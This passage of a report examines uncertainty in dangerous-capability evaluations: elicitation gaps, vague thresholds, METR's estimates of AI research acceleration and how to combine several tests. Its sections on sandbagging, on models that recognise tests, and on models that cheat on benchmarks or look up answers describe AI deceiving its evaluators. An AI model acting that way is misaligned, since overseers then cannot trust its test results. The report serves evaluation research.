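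The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may explain part of the gap.

A better-known scaffold does not necessarily perform better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the evaluator's own general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial ones that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their models. METR, which is independent of both companies, measures a model's time horizon, roughly how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The commercial scaffold produced a longer time horizon in 50.7% of resampled datasets for Claude Opus 4.5, about what chance would give, and in 14.5% for GPT-5. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 barely changed its result.

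Older results tended to show larger gaps between light and heavy elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's 2024 finding that, on some tasks, elicitation affected performance much more than model version did. Starace cites an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. Recent gaps range from about zero to 28 points, with no clear trend as models have improved. A range of 0 to 10 for the example company is therefore a moderate assumption, and a cautious company that had done little work on elicitation would choose a wider one.

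### Recovering abilities that someone has hidden

None of these comparisons shows how much ability the best attempt failed to elicit. To measure that, researchers need a model whose full ability they already know. The 2024 paper *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* introduced a way to make one by training a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers can then try to recover the ability without the password and compare the result with the model's performance when the password is given.

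*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which means concealing ability during a test. The two teams came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test, and the other team had to identify those two. With 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary prompts and examine the models' internal workings, the second team classified one model correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

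The team was much better at restoring the performance of underperforming models than at identifying them. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task fully restored the performance of both underperforming models, although the researchers confirmed one of the two results only after the contest. Prompting was unreliable. Identification was difficult partly because the same training also improved some honest models, in one case by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions.

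Recovering the ability is more useful for a threshold decision, since the developer needs to know what the model can do, whatever the reason for its low score. But the recovered score can be too high. Training raised one model's score on a set of hacking exercises by about 35 points, although it had been hiding only 13. The extra points may still count if attackers could train the model themselves, as they could if the developer published its weights.

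The success may not carry over to other cases. Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance planted by researchers may be easier to remove than underperformance that arises on its own. Their tests also all had clear right answers. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that nobody can write a correct demonstration of something no human knows how to do.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it can tell a test from real use, and newer models are better at telling the difference. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts from a set of 746 came from tests or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

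Models show this ability when asked. Li and colleagues did not measure how often a model considers, unprompted, whether it is being tested, or whether it then acts differently. A model that recognizes a test could underperform on purpose, or it could cheat if it concludes that only the score matters. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), an explicit cue that the model was being tested helped weak models and hurt strong instruction-tuned ones, so testers can't assume that such cues affect every model the same way.

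The bias model used above treats b as an unknown number unrelated to the threshold. Deliberate underperformance would undermine that assumption. If an AI model held back only on tests of dangerous abilities, b could be largest where a pass would be most harmful, and a range estimated from ordinary benchmarks would be far too narrow.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and scored slightly lower on one group of biological tests. Mowshowitz worries about underperformance but says this is more a general concern than a response to these scores. The small drop could just as well be chance or a side effect of training for other skills. OpenAI classified the model as High in biology anyway, so the drop did not lead to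 a lower classification.

### Better elicitation and safety margins

Refusals are probably the easiest source of bias to remove. Attackers can often get past a model's refusals, so a test of the public version may measure its willingness to answer more than its ability. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how developers keep versions of a model with reduced safety restrictions, sometimes with extra training in the ability of concern.

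The independent evaluator SecureBio had access to several such versions before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists these versions, which shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. The table shows how often each version refused in a test of whether an AI agent can get around DNA order screening.

| Variant | Requests refused |
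|---|---|
| Biological classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Biological classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| "Railfree", with no biological safeguards, never released | 0% |
| Full production safeguards, three configurations | 100% |

The classifiers are separate filters around the model, so any refusals with them off come from the model's own training. The first version rarely refused, and after SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied the updated version.

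The railfree variant scored 69.8% on the same test. A tester with access only to the production configurations would have seen only refusals and, if careless, might have recorded an ability of zero. That would make b about 70 points, roughly two and a half times the largest gap Starace found between scaffolds.

SecureBio left refused questions out of the score on multiple-choice and other knowledge tests. The first version with classifiers off scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, where the expert baseline was 21.6%. Leaving out refusals works if the refused questions are about as hard as the answered ones, but the score is still too low if a model refuses mainly the questions it would have answered well.

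Outside testers can catch mistakes that a developer missed, but they have limited time and depend on the developer for access. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November. OpenAI suggested ways to elicit the model's full ability, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. In its published principles, SecureBio commits to disclosing which configurations it had access to and to saying when that access was inadequate. METR based its assessment of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation.

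Testers' effort should depend on whom they are imitating. The Frontier Model Forum advises matching it to what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. Shah and colleagues note that an attacker may put in much more effort than a developer's testers, and propose compensating by giving the testers who attack a model's safeguards extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

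Even perfect elicitation on the day of the test can become inadequate later, because people keep finding better ways to use a released model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes 72 runs in which strong AI models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones. On tasks that involved working out what other people believe, the scaffolds brought the weaker models close to the level of much stronger ones. A model that passes today could therefore become more capable next year, if a better model writes its scaffold.

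Developers can allow for this with a fixed margin. If the example company expects later techniques to add 5 points, it can lower its acceptance limit from 35.5 to 30.5. It can also give the verdict an expiry date and test again, which the Frontier Model Forum suggests doing instead of using a margin or alongside one. A shorter validity period justifies a smaller margin. METR expressed its margin for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as time, by asking whether the risk would still be low after six more months of rapid progress. The EU code also requires safety margins in the tiers that developers use to judge risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

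### Scores that are too high

The assumption that b is never negative fails in several situations. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a benchmark can overstate ability as easily as understate it. Test questions leak into training data, and developers can train directly for a task specified precisely enough to score automatically, without making the model much better at similar real-world work. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) adds the case of a model that recognises a benchmark and looks up the answers. Such a model has shown some skill at research, but perhaps not the skill the testers wanted to measure.

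Elicitation can also inflate a score. When Taylor and colleagues trained models on one winning game of tic-tac-toe, most then won nearly every game. The opponent always played the same way, so the models only had to repeat the demonstrated moves.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that a single genuine success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of how likely a model is to succeed on a typical attempt. If the threshold requires reliable ability, a model that succeeds once in fifty attempts does not meet it.

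If the example company let b range from −5 to 10 instead of 0 to 10, the probability that its model was below the threshold would rise from 57% to 69%. A developer that wants its model to pass therefore has a reason to argue that its scores are inflated. But inflated and understated scores don't deserve the same treatment, because an undeserved success often leaves evidence that testers can look for. METR used an AI model to scan its runs for cheating and had a person review the suspicious ones. It also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers over stray spaces, and rescored them. A developer that suspects inflated scores can check its own runs in the same way or replace leaked questions with new ones, and then extend b below zero only to cover inflation it can show remains.

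## Thresholds that are vaguely defined

The calculations so far compare the model's score with a threshold of 50%. Real policies describe their thresholds in words, and people who agree on a score can still disagree about what those words require.

When a quantity is vaguely defined, metrologists call the resulting doubt definitional uncertainty. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the field's standard dictionary, defines it as the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition of the quantity being measured. In practice, no measurement of that quantity can have a smaller uncertainty. For example, a one-metre steel bar grows by about 0.1 millimetres when it warms from 10 to 20 °C. If a customer asks for its length without naming a temperature, even an instrument accurate to 0.001 millimetres can't determine it to better than about 0.1 millimetres.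 Adding "at 20 °C" to the request solves the problem without a better instrument.

Suppose the example company's policy requires safeguards for any model that can solve "about half" of the dangerous tasks. The engineers take this to mean 50%, and the safety team takes it to mean 45%. The model that scored 44 still has a probability of about 0.88 of being below the engineers' limit, but its probability of being below the safety team's limit is Φ((45 − 44)/5), or about 0.58. The break-even ratio falls from 7.7 to 1.4.

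More testing might settle this case, since a model that truly solves 44% of the tasks is under both limits. But a model that truly solves 47% would pass on one reading and fail on the other, even if the company ran every task in the pool.

If the limit could lie anywhere from 45 to 50, its standard deviation is 5/√12, or about 1.4 points. With 100 tasks this hardly matters, because the combined standard uncertainty rises only from 5.0 to 5.2. Adding tasks reduces the sampling error but not the vagueness, so beyond about 1,200 tasks the policy's wording contributes more uncertainty than sampling does.

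The policy's owners still have to choose which reading applies. They should do this before they see a score, just as they should with the decision rule. If the company instead gave each reading equal weight and reported a probability of 0.73, it would be treating the policy's meaning as an unknown fact, like the model's ability.

### What current thresholds leave open

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known kinds of weapons. The other covers models that let a well-resourced team develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few specialists who could otherwise do it. The table compares them with OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity.

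| | Anthropic, known weapons | Anthropic, new weapons | OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Nobody, or someone who gives only a broad goal |
| Compared with what | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | No comparison needed |
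| How much the model must do | Help "significantly" | Replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | Break into many well-defended systems, or attack them in new ways |
| How reliably | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| With how much computing power | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

If a threshold doesn't specify a baseline, the choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses it. In a hypothetical trial, 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine, 20% with an AI model from 2023 and 30% with the new model. If "significantly" means at least doubling the success rate, the new model crosses the threshold when compared with the search engine but not when compared with the older model.

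Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026. The footnotes now address the baseline, the team and the scale of harm, which must be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. This improves on the other weapons threshold, but evaluators would still have to decide whether a team that succeeds one time in twenty "could" develop the weapon.

### How the success rate changes the answer

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes one way to decide how reliably a model must succeed. Testers group tasks by difficulty, run the model on each task several times and plot its success rate against difficulty. They choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses that rate.

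The choice of rate has a large effect. In the simple item response model used earlier, a model of ability θ has a success rate r on tasks of difficulty

b = θ − ln(r / (1 − r))

At a success rate of 50%, the capability level is θ. At 10% it is θ + 2.2, and at 80% it is θ − 1.4. The same results can therefore give levels 3.6 units apart, depending on the success rate chosen. In the earlier comparison of easy and hard tests, a model at the threshold and one that the developer wanted to pass were one unit apart.

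METR publishes its time horizons, which express difficulty as the time a task takes a human, at two success rates. Its estimates for three models from the winter of 2025–26 are:

| Model | Time horizon at 50% success | Time horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 55 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 hours 30 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |

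If a policy set its threshold at an eight-hour working day, Opus 4.6 would be well over it at a 50% success rate but far under it at 80%. Extending the same curve to Irregular's 10% gives a horizon of about 480 hours, or 12 working weeks, though that is far beyond anything the tests cover.

The 50% figure is now hard to measure for newer models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. The 80% figure should stay measurable for longer because it depends on shorter tasks.

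The right success rate for a threshold depends on the threat. An attacker who can immediately see whether an exploit worked, and can easily try again, needs only a low rate. At 10% per attempt, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. But if a single failure ruins a ten-step plan, even an 80% success rate per step gives the plan only an 11% chance of success. A policy that covers both kinds of threat probably needs two rates.

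### Anthropic's threshold for accelerating research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research puts a number on an even vaguer idea, that AI has begun to speed up its own development. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress also meets the threshold. For this, Anthropic must observe or predict overall capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect, and also at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that makes further acceleration likely.

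Footnotes define "sustained" as lasting at least three generations of models and "double" as making two years' progress at the earlier rate in one year. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple every year, their combined effect grew 9-fold in a normal year and would grow 81-fold in a year at double the rate.

Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision excluded cases in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the actual pace stays level because other sources of progress have slowed. Anthropic excluded them because the existing trend might continue without accelerating.

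In the footnote that defines "double", Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. In its example, if compute still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. A company could therefore find that AI has made its researchers ten times as productive but only doubled its progress.

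Productivity is also hard to define. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain strictly, as one where the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI tools if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents reported that AI tools made them about three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some colleagues at METR disagreed.

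### What METR found

Anthropic's earlier evidence on this threshold included a small staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 staff. The main published measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving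 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

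If the estimate of 1.9 is the middle of a probability distribution with that interval, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is at least 2, the threshold. The company would have to treat the threshold as crossed under guarded acceptance at 95%, but not under guarded rejection. Anthropic's definition doesn't specify either rule. It requires the company to "observe or expect" a doubling but only to find it "plausible" that automation is substantially responsible, so the two halves of the test seem to have different standards of proof, and neither standard is numerical.

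The confidence interval also understates the uncertainty, because it covers only one way of analysing the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other developers. That range is wider than the confidence interval. Some of the variation reflects ordinary disagreement about statistics, but much of it comes from questions that a fuller definition would answer.

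One such question is when the acceleration began. In earlier estimates that ended with Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that growth in the index had risen 1.86-fold if the change came at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold if it came at Opus 4.6. Another is whether the pace changed or the company made a single leap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump at Mythos with the same pace before and after, but argues that the unreleased models METR included rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well.

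The difference matters because the threshold is meant to detect progress that speeds up further progress. A one-time leap could double a single year's progress without making progress any faster the next year.

The choice of models and tasks also matters. Anthropic's definition refers to progress in "aggregate capabilities" without naming an index, and METR's estimate covers tasks with clear answers. METR considers the link between performance on these tasks and wider real-world ability uncertain, and notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. METR also saw evidence beyond the index, most of which Anthropic redacted, but reports that much of it, too, had "multiple plausible interpretations".

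Anthropic and METR therefore reached different verdicts from similar evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described research as significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning.

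By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the same definition that Anthropic had already crossed it. That reading is reasonable given the published figures, but others are possible. METR's best estimate is about 2, the attribution to AI easily meets a standard of "plausible", and the remaining doubt is mostly about what Anthropic meant by the definition.

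### Precise or vague

A precise threshold lets outsiders check whether a model has crossed it, but it can be based on the wrong measure. Some regulators use training compute because it is easy to count, and OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, so a developer could stay within the limit while making its models much more capable.

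Developers can also game a precise rule without breaking it. If the acceleration threshold depended on a named index, a company could keep its measured acceleration down without slowing its research. It could leave an internal model out of the calculation, put off testing it, or choose a fast-moving period as the baseline.

Anthropic's policy now leaves more to judgement. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance, arguing that they could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. These are fair points, and a company still using its 2023 tests would now be measuring the wrong things.

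Vague thresholds require judgement, which is a problem when the judge has a stake in the result. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the company concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold, it must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, and it must delay development in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors and can't yet make a strong case for safety. The people who interpret the wording therefore work for the company that a stricter interpretation would burden. Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting METR to check, and it acknowledges that people may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

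A numerical threshold does not help if nobody can measure the quantity it refers to. *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 proposal from the policy institute IAPS, suggests defining the levels that trigger stronger safeguards as probabilities of harm before safeguards are applied, such as 0.01% a year. Two evaluators would agree on where that threshold was, but their estimates of a model's risk could still differ by a factor of a hundred, so they could disagree about whether the model had reached it.

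### Definitions that evaluators could share

A useful definition would lead two competent teams with the same data to the same verdict. For the acceleration threshold, it would specify the index and its version, and include every internal model from the day most employees could use it. It would also fix the baseline period, say whether a one-off jump counts, and include a decision rule. For instance, the company could treat the threshold as crossed unless the whole 95% interval is below 2. Under that rule, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would meet the first half of the test, and only the cause of the acceleration would remain in dispute.

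Causes are harder to define, but a developer can still publish information that helps in judging them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power, with outside evaluators monitoring the figures. The figures on AI-performed research and computing power would help to separate automation from other explanations for faster progress, but they would not measure how much progress a given share of automation causes.

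For weapons and cyber thresholds, the definition would fill in the blank cells of the table by specifying a baseline, a success rate, a number of attempts and a computing budget. Irregular adds that a test should run in a controlled environment, under conditions that others can reproduce.

The developer can then test the definition by giving two evaluators the same model and the same written threshold, much as laboratories routinely measure identical samples to see whether their results agree. If one evaluator reports 44% and the other 52%, each with a standard uncertainty of 2 points, the 8-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because its standard uncertainty is only about 2.8 points. The evaluators have probably measured different things, and comparing their choices would show which words to fix. It would be far easier to discover the ambiguity this way than during a dispute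 over a finished model.

Until a company clarifies a vague threshold, it needs a default interpretation. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and the same principle would suit a policy that a developer writes for itself. In the example, the company would use 45% as its threshold. With a 95% guard band, the highest passing score would drop from 41 to 36. The stricter limit would give the company a good reason to define "about half".

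A company can also use both vague and precise thresholds. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties. A precise threshold could trigger those duties automatically, and the company's leaders could use their judgement only to add to them. The company then could not avoid the duties after a bad score, and after a good score it could still act on a danger that the test had missed.

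## Combining several evaluations into one decision

Developers seldom rely on one test for a dangerous ability. Before deciding whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, a company may have benchmark scores, reports from experts who tried to misuse the model, and perhaps results from a trial with human volunteers. It has to turn these results into a single pass or fail. It can use a logical rule, such as failing the model if any result indicates danger, or combine the scores into a weighted index and compare that with a limit. It can also have experts weigh the evidence by a fixed procedure, known as structured expert judgment.

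### Any test or every test

Suppose the example company has five tests of the same ability. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly signalling danger for a model safely below the threshold, and an 80% chance of correctly signalling it for a model well above. If the tests err independently and one signal is enough to fail a model, the chance that the safe model fails is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

If the company fails a model only when all five tests signal danger, the chance that it catches the dangerous one is

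0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

The any-test rule misses the dangerous model only about once in 3,000 times, and the all-test rule fails the safe one only about once in 3 million. Requiring two signals out of five looks like a good compromise because it fails the safe model 2.3% of the time and catches the dangerous one 99.3% of the time.

These figures depend on the tests being independent, which they rarely are. If testers used the same weak scaffold throughout, all five scores could be too low. We can represent this simply by assuming that, with probability ρ, a shared cause gives all five tests the same result, and that otherwise they err independently. The correlation between any two tests is then ρ.

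| A model fails if danger is signalled by | Model | Fails if ρ = 0 | Fails if ρ = 0.5 | Fails if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one test | Safe | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| Any one test | Dangerous | over 99.9% | 90% | 80% |
| At least two tests | Safe | 2.3% | 3.6% | 5% |
| At least two tests | Dangerous | 99.3% | 90% | 80% |
| All five tests | Safe | under 0.1% | 2.5% | 5% |
| All five tests | Dangerous | 33% | 56% | 80% |

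Correlation makes the any-test rule fail fewer safe models and the all-test rule catch more dangerous ones, but it makes the two-signal rule fail more safe models and catch fewer dangerous ones. It also removes most of the protection that the any-test rule seemed to offer. At a correlation of 0.5, that rule misses a tenth of dangerous models. At a correlation of 1, five tests give no more information than one.

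The company could keep the any-test rule but make each test harder to trigger. If each test wrongly flags 1% of safe models, the five together wrongly flag about 5%. If errors are normally distributed, each test catches only 57% of dangerous models, but five independent tests catch 98%. If the tests' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the five catch 78%, slightly fewer than one of the original tests would catch alone. A sixth test that works differently is therefore likely to help more than another test of the same kind.

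### Several abilities, each with its own limit

Chemists often have to check one item against several limits, such as limits on the amount of each active ingredient in a tablet. Kuselman, Pennecchi and colleagues (2021) wrote a guide to this problem for two chemistry bodies, IUPAC and CITAC. They call the risk of a wrong decision about one component the particular risk, and the risk of a wrong decision about the whole item the total risk. The total risk can be substantial even when every particular risk is small.

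If the components are independent, the probability that the item meets every limit is the product of the separate conformance probabilities. With five components at 95% each, it is 77%, and with ten it is 60%. If the components are correlated, the calculation needs their joint probability distribution.

Before combining test results, an AI developer has to know whether the tests measure one ability or several. Suppose a model scores 44 on each of five tests, each with a threshold of 50 and an independent standard uncertainty of 5 points. If all five measure the same ability, the developer can average them. The uncertainty falls to 2.2 points, and the probability that the model is below the threshold is 99.6%. If they measure five separate abilities, any of which would be dangerous alone, the probability that the model is below all five thresholds is only 54%.

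To be 95% sure about all five abilities, the company would need to be about 99% sure about each. The guard band would widen from 1.65u to 2.32u, and the highest passing score on each test would fall from 41 to 38.

### When one missing skill is enough

Some harms require several abilities. A novice who wants to make a biological weapon needs laboratory skills as well as knowledge, so a model that cannot help with the laboratory work may not enable the novice to make one, however well it answers questions about viruses. The Frontier Model Forum calls a test of such a skill a bottleneck assessment. If the model truly lacks the skill, the developer can clear it despite high scores on other tests.

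There is usually more than one way to cause a given harm. Irregular treats each way as a set of minimum abilities, and considers the risk present if a model meets any one complete set. To pass, a model must therefore lack at least one ability in every set. If the company is 95% sure, for each of two sets, that the model lacks a required ability, and the two judgements are independent, it can be only about 90% sure that the model meets neither set. If both judgements rest on the same missing ability, it can still be 95% sure.

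Under bottleneck reasoning, which is an all-test rule, a model fails only if it appears to have every necessary skill. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold on five skills, and each test independently has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that it lacks the skill. The chance of a false pass is then 23%, because one wrong result is enough. The company can avoid this increase by naming the bottleneck before testing instead of looking for the lowest score afterwards.

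The test also has to be a rule-out test, meaning a low score is good evidence that the model lacks the skill. The Frontier Model Forum suggests comparing novices who use the model with human experts. If the novices still perform well below expert level, the bottleneck probably remains. This assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level, but a novice who is half as good as an expert and can try many times might also be dangerous.

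Even a perfect test of a skill cannot show that the harm requires it. If the company is 98% sure that a model lacks the skill but only 85% sure that the harm requires it, the probability that the argument for a pass holds is about 83%. Further testing of the model can raise that to 85% at most. An attacker might also get the missing skill elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of combining a model that is good at generating ideas with one that is good at implementing them. A bottleneck best justifies a pass when experts agree that every realistic route to the harm needs the skill, the model is far from having it, and attackers can't easily hire someone or use another tool to supply it.

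### How a capability index works

A weighted index replaces separate verdicts on each test with one number. In the simplest kind, the developer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, so a low score on one test can offset a high score on another. That makes sense for tests of one broad ability, but it can hide a dangerous skill in one area. With equal weights, a model that scores 90% on exploit-writing and 30% on each of four other tests averages 42%, which is below a limit of 50%.

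The research group Epoch AI derives the weights in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from data. The index combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch AI uses models tested on the same benchmarks to work out which benchmarks are harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

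expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the item response model used earlier, with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks and a slope that can vary. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

A benchmark's slope determines how steeply its scores rise with capability. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with capabilities near 145, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

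Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together with a Bayesian model. The Bayesian model starts from wide, flat priors for capability and difficulty, and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Epoch AI includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. This produces a probability distribution for each AI model's capability, which Epoch AI reports as a mean and a 90% interval. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the Bayesian version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates than the earlier method and allows direct comparisons between AI models.

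The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, so those two scores have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

A developer could use these intervals in a decision rule. The upper end of a 90% interval is the 95th percentile, so guarded acceptance at 95% requires the upper end to lie below the threshold. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. If a policy set its threshold at 148, o3 would pass under simple acceptance and fail under guarded acceptance. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so o3's interval is as wide as about 12 weeks of progress at that rate.

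The interval leaves out some important errors. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks and may report only flattering results. It reduces selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, which can slightly change a model's score even if nobody has retested it. A policy that used the index would have to name a fixed version, or a model could cross the threshold because of other models' results.

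### METR's fourth-quarter update

METR's time horizon also combines many tests into one number. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR normally runs the AI model six times per task, then fits a logistic curve relating the model's success rate to the time a human expert needs for the task.

METR's time-horizon estimates were already very uncertain below its 16-hour limit, because it had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long humans would take on them. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a central estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a policy had set its threshold at eight hours, this measurement could not have established whether the model was above or below it.

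METR's update for the fourth quarter of 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a capability index, the MCI, as well as time horizons. It concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and also "getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

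A computer can check whether code works, but people have to judge whether an evaluation is useful, which is slower and adds disagreement between judges. An index alone cannot settle how much a model's failure at these tasks should count. If good judgement is a bottleneck for automating research, failure is strong evidence for a pass. But if AI can greatly speed up research while humans supply the judgement, averaging in those failures would make the model look safer than it is.

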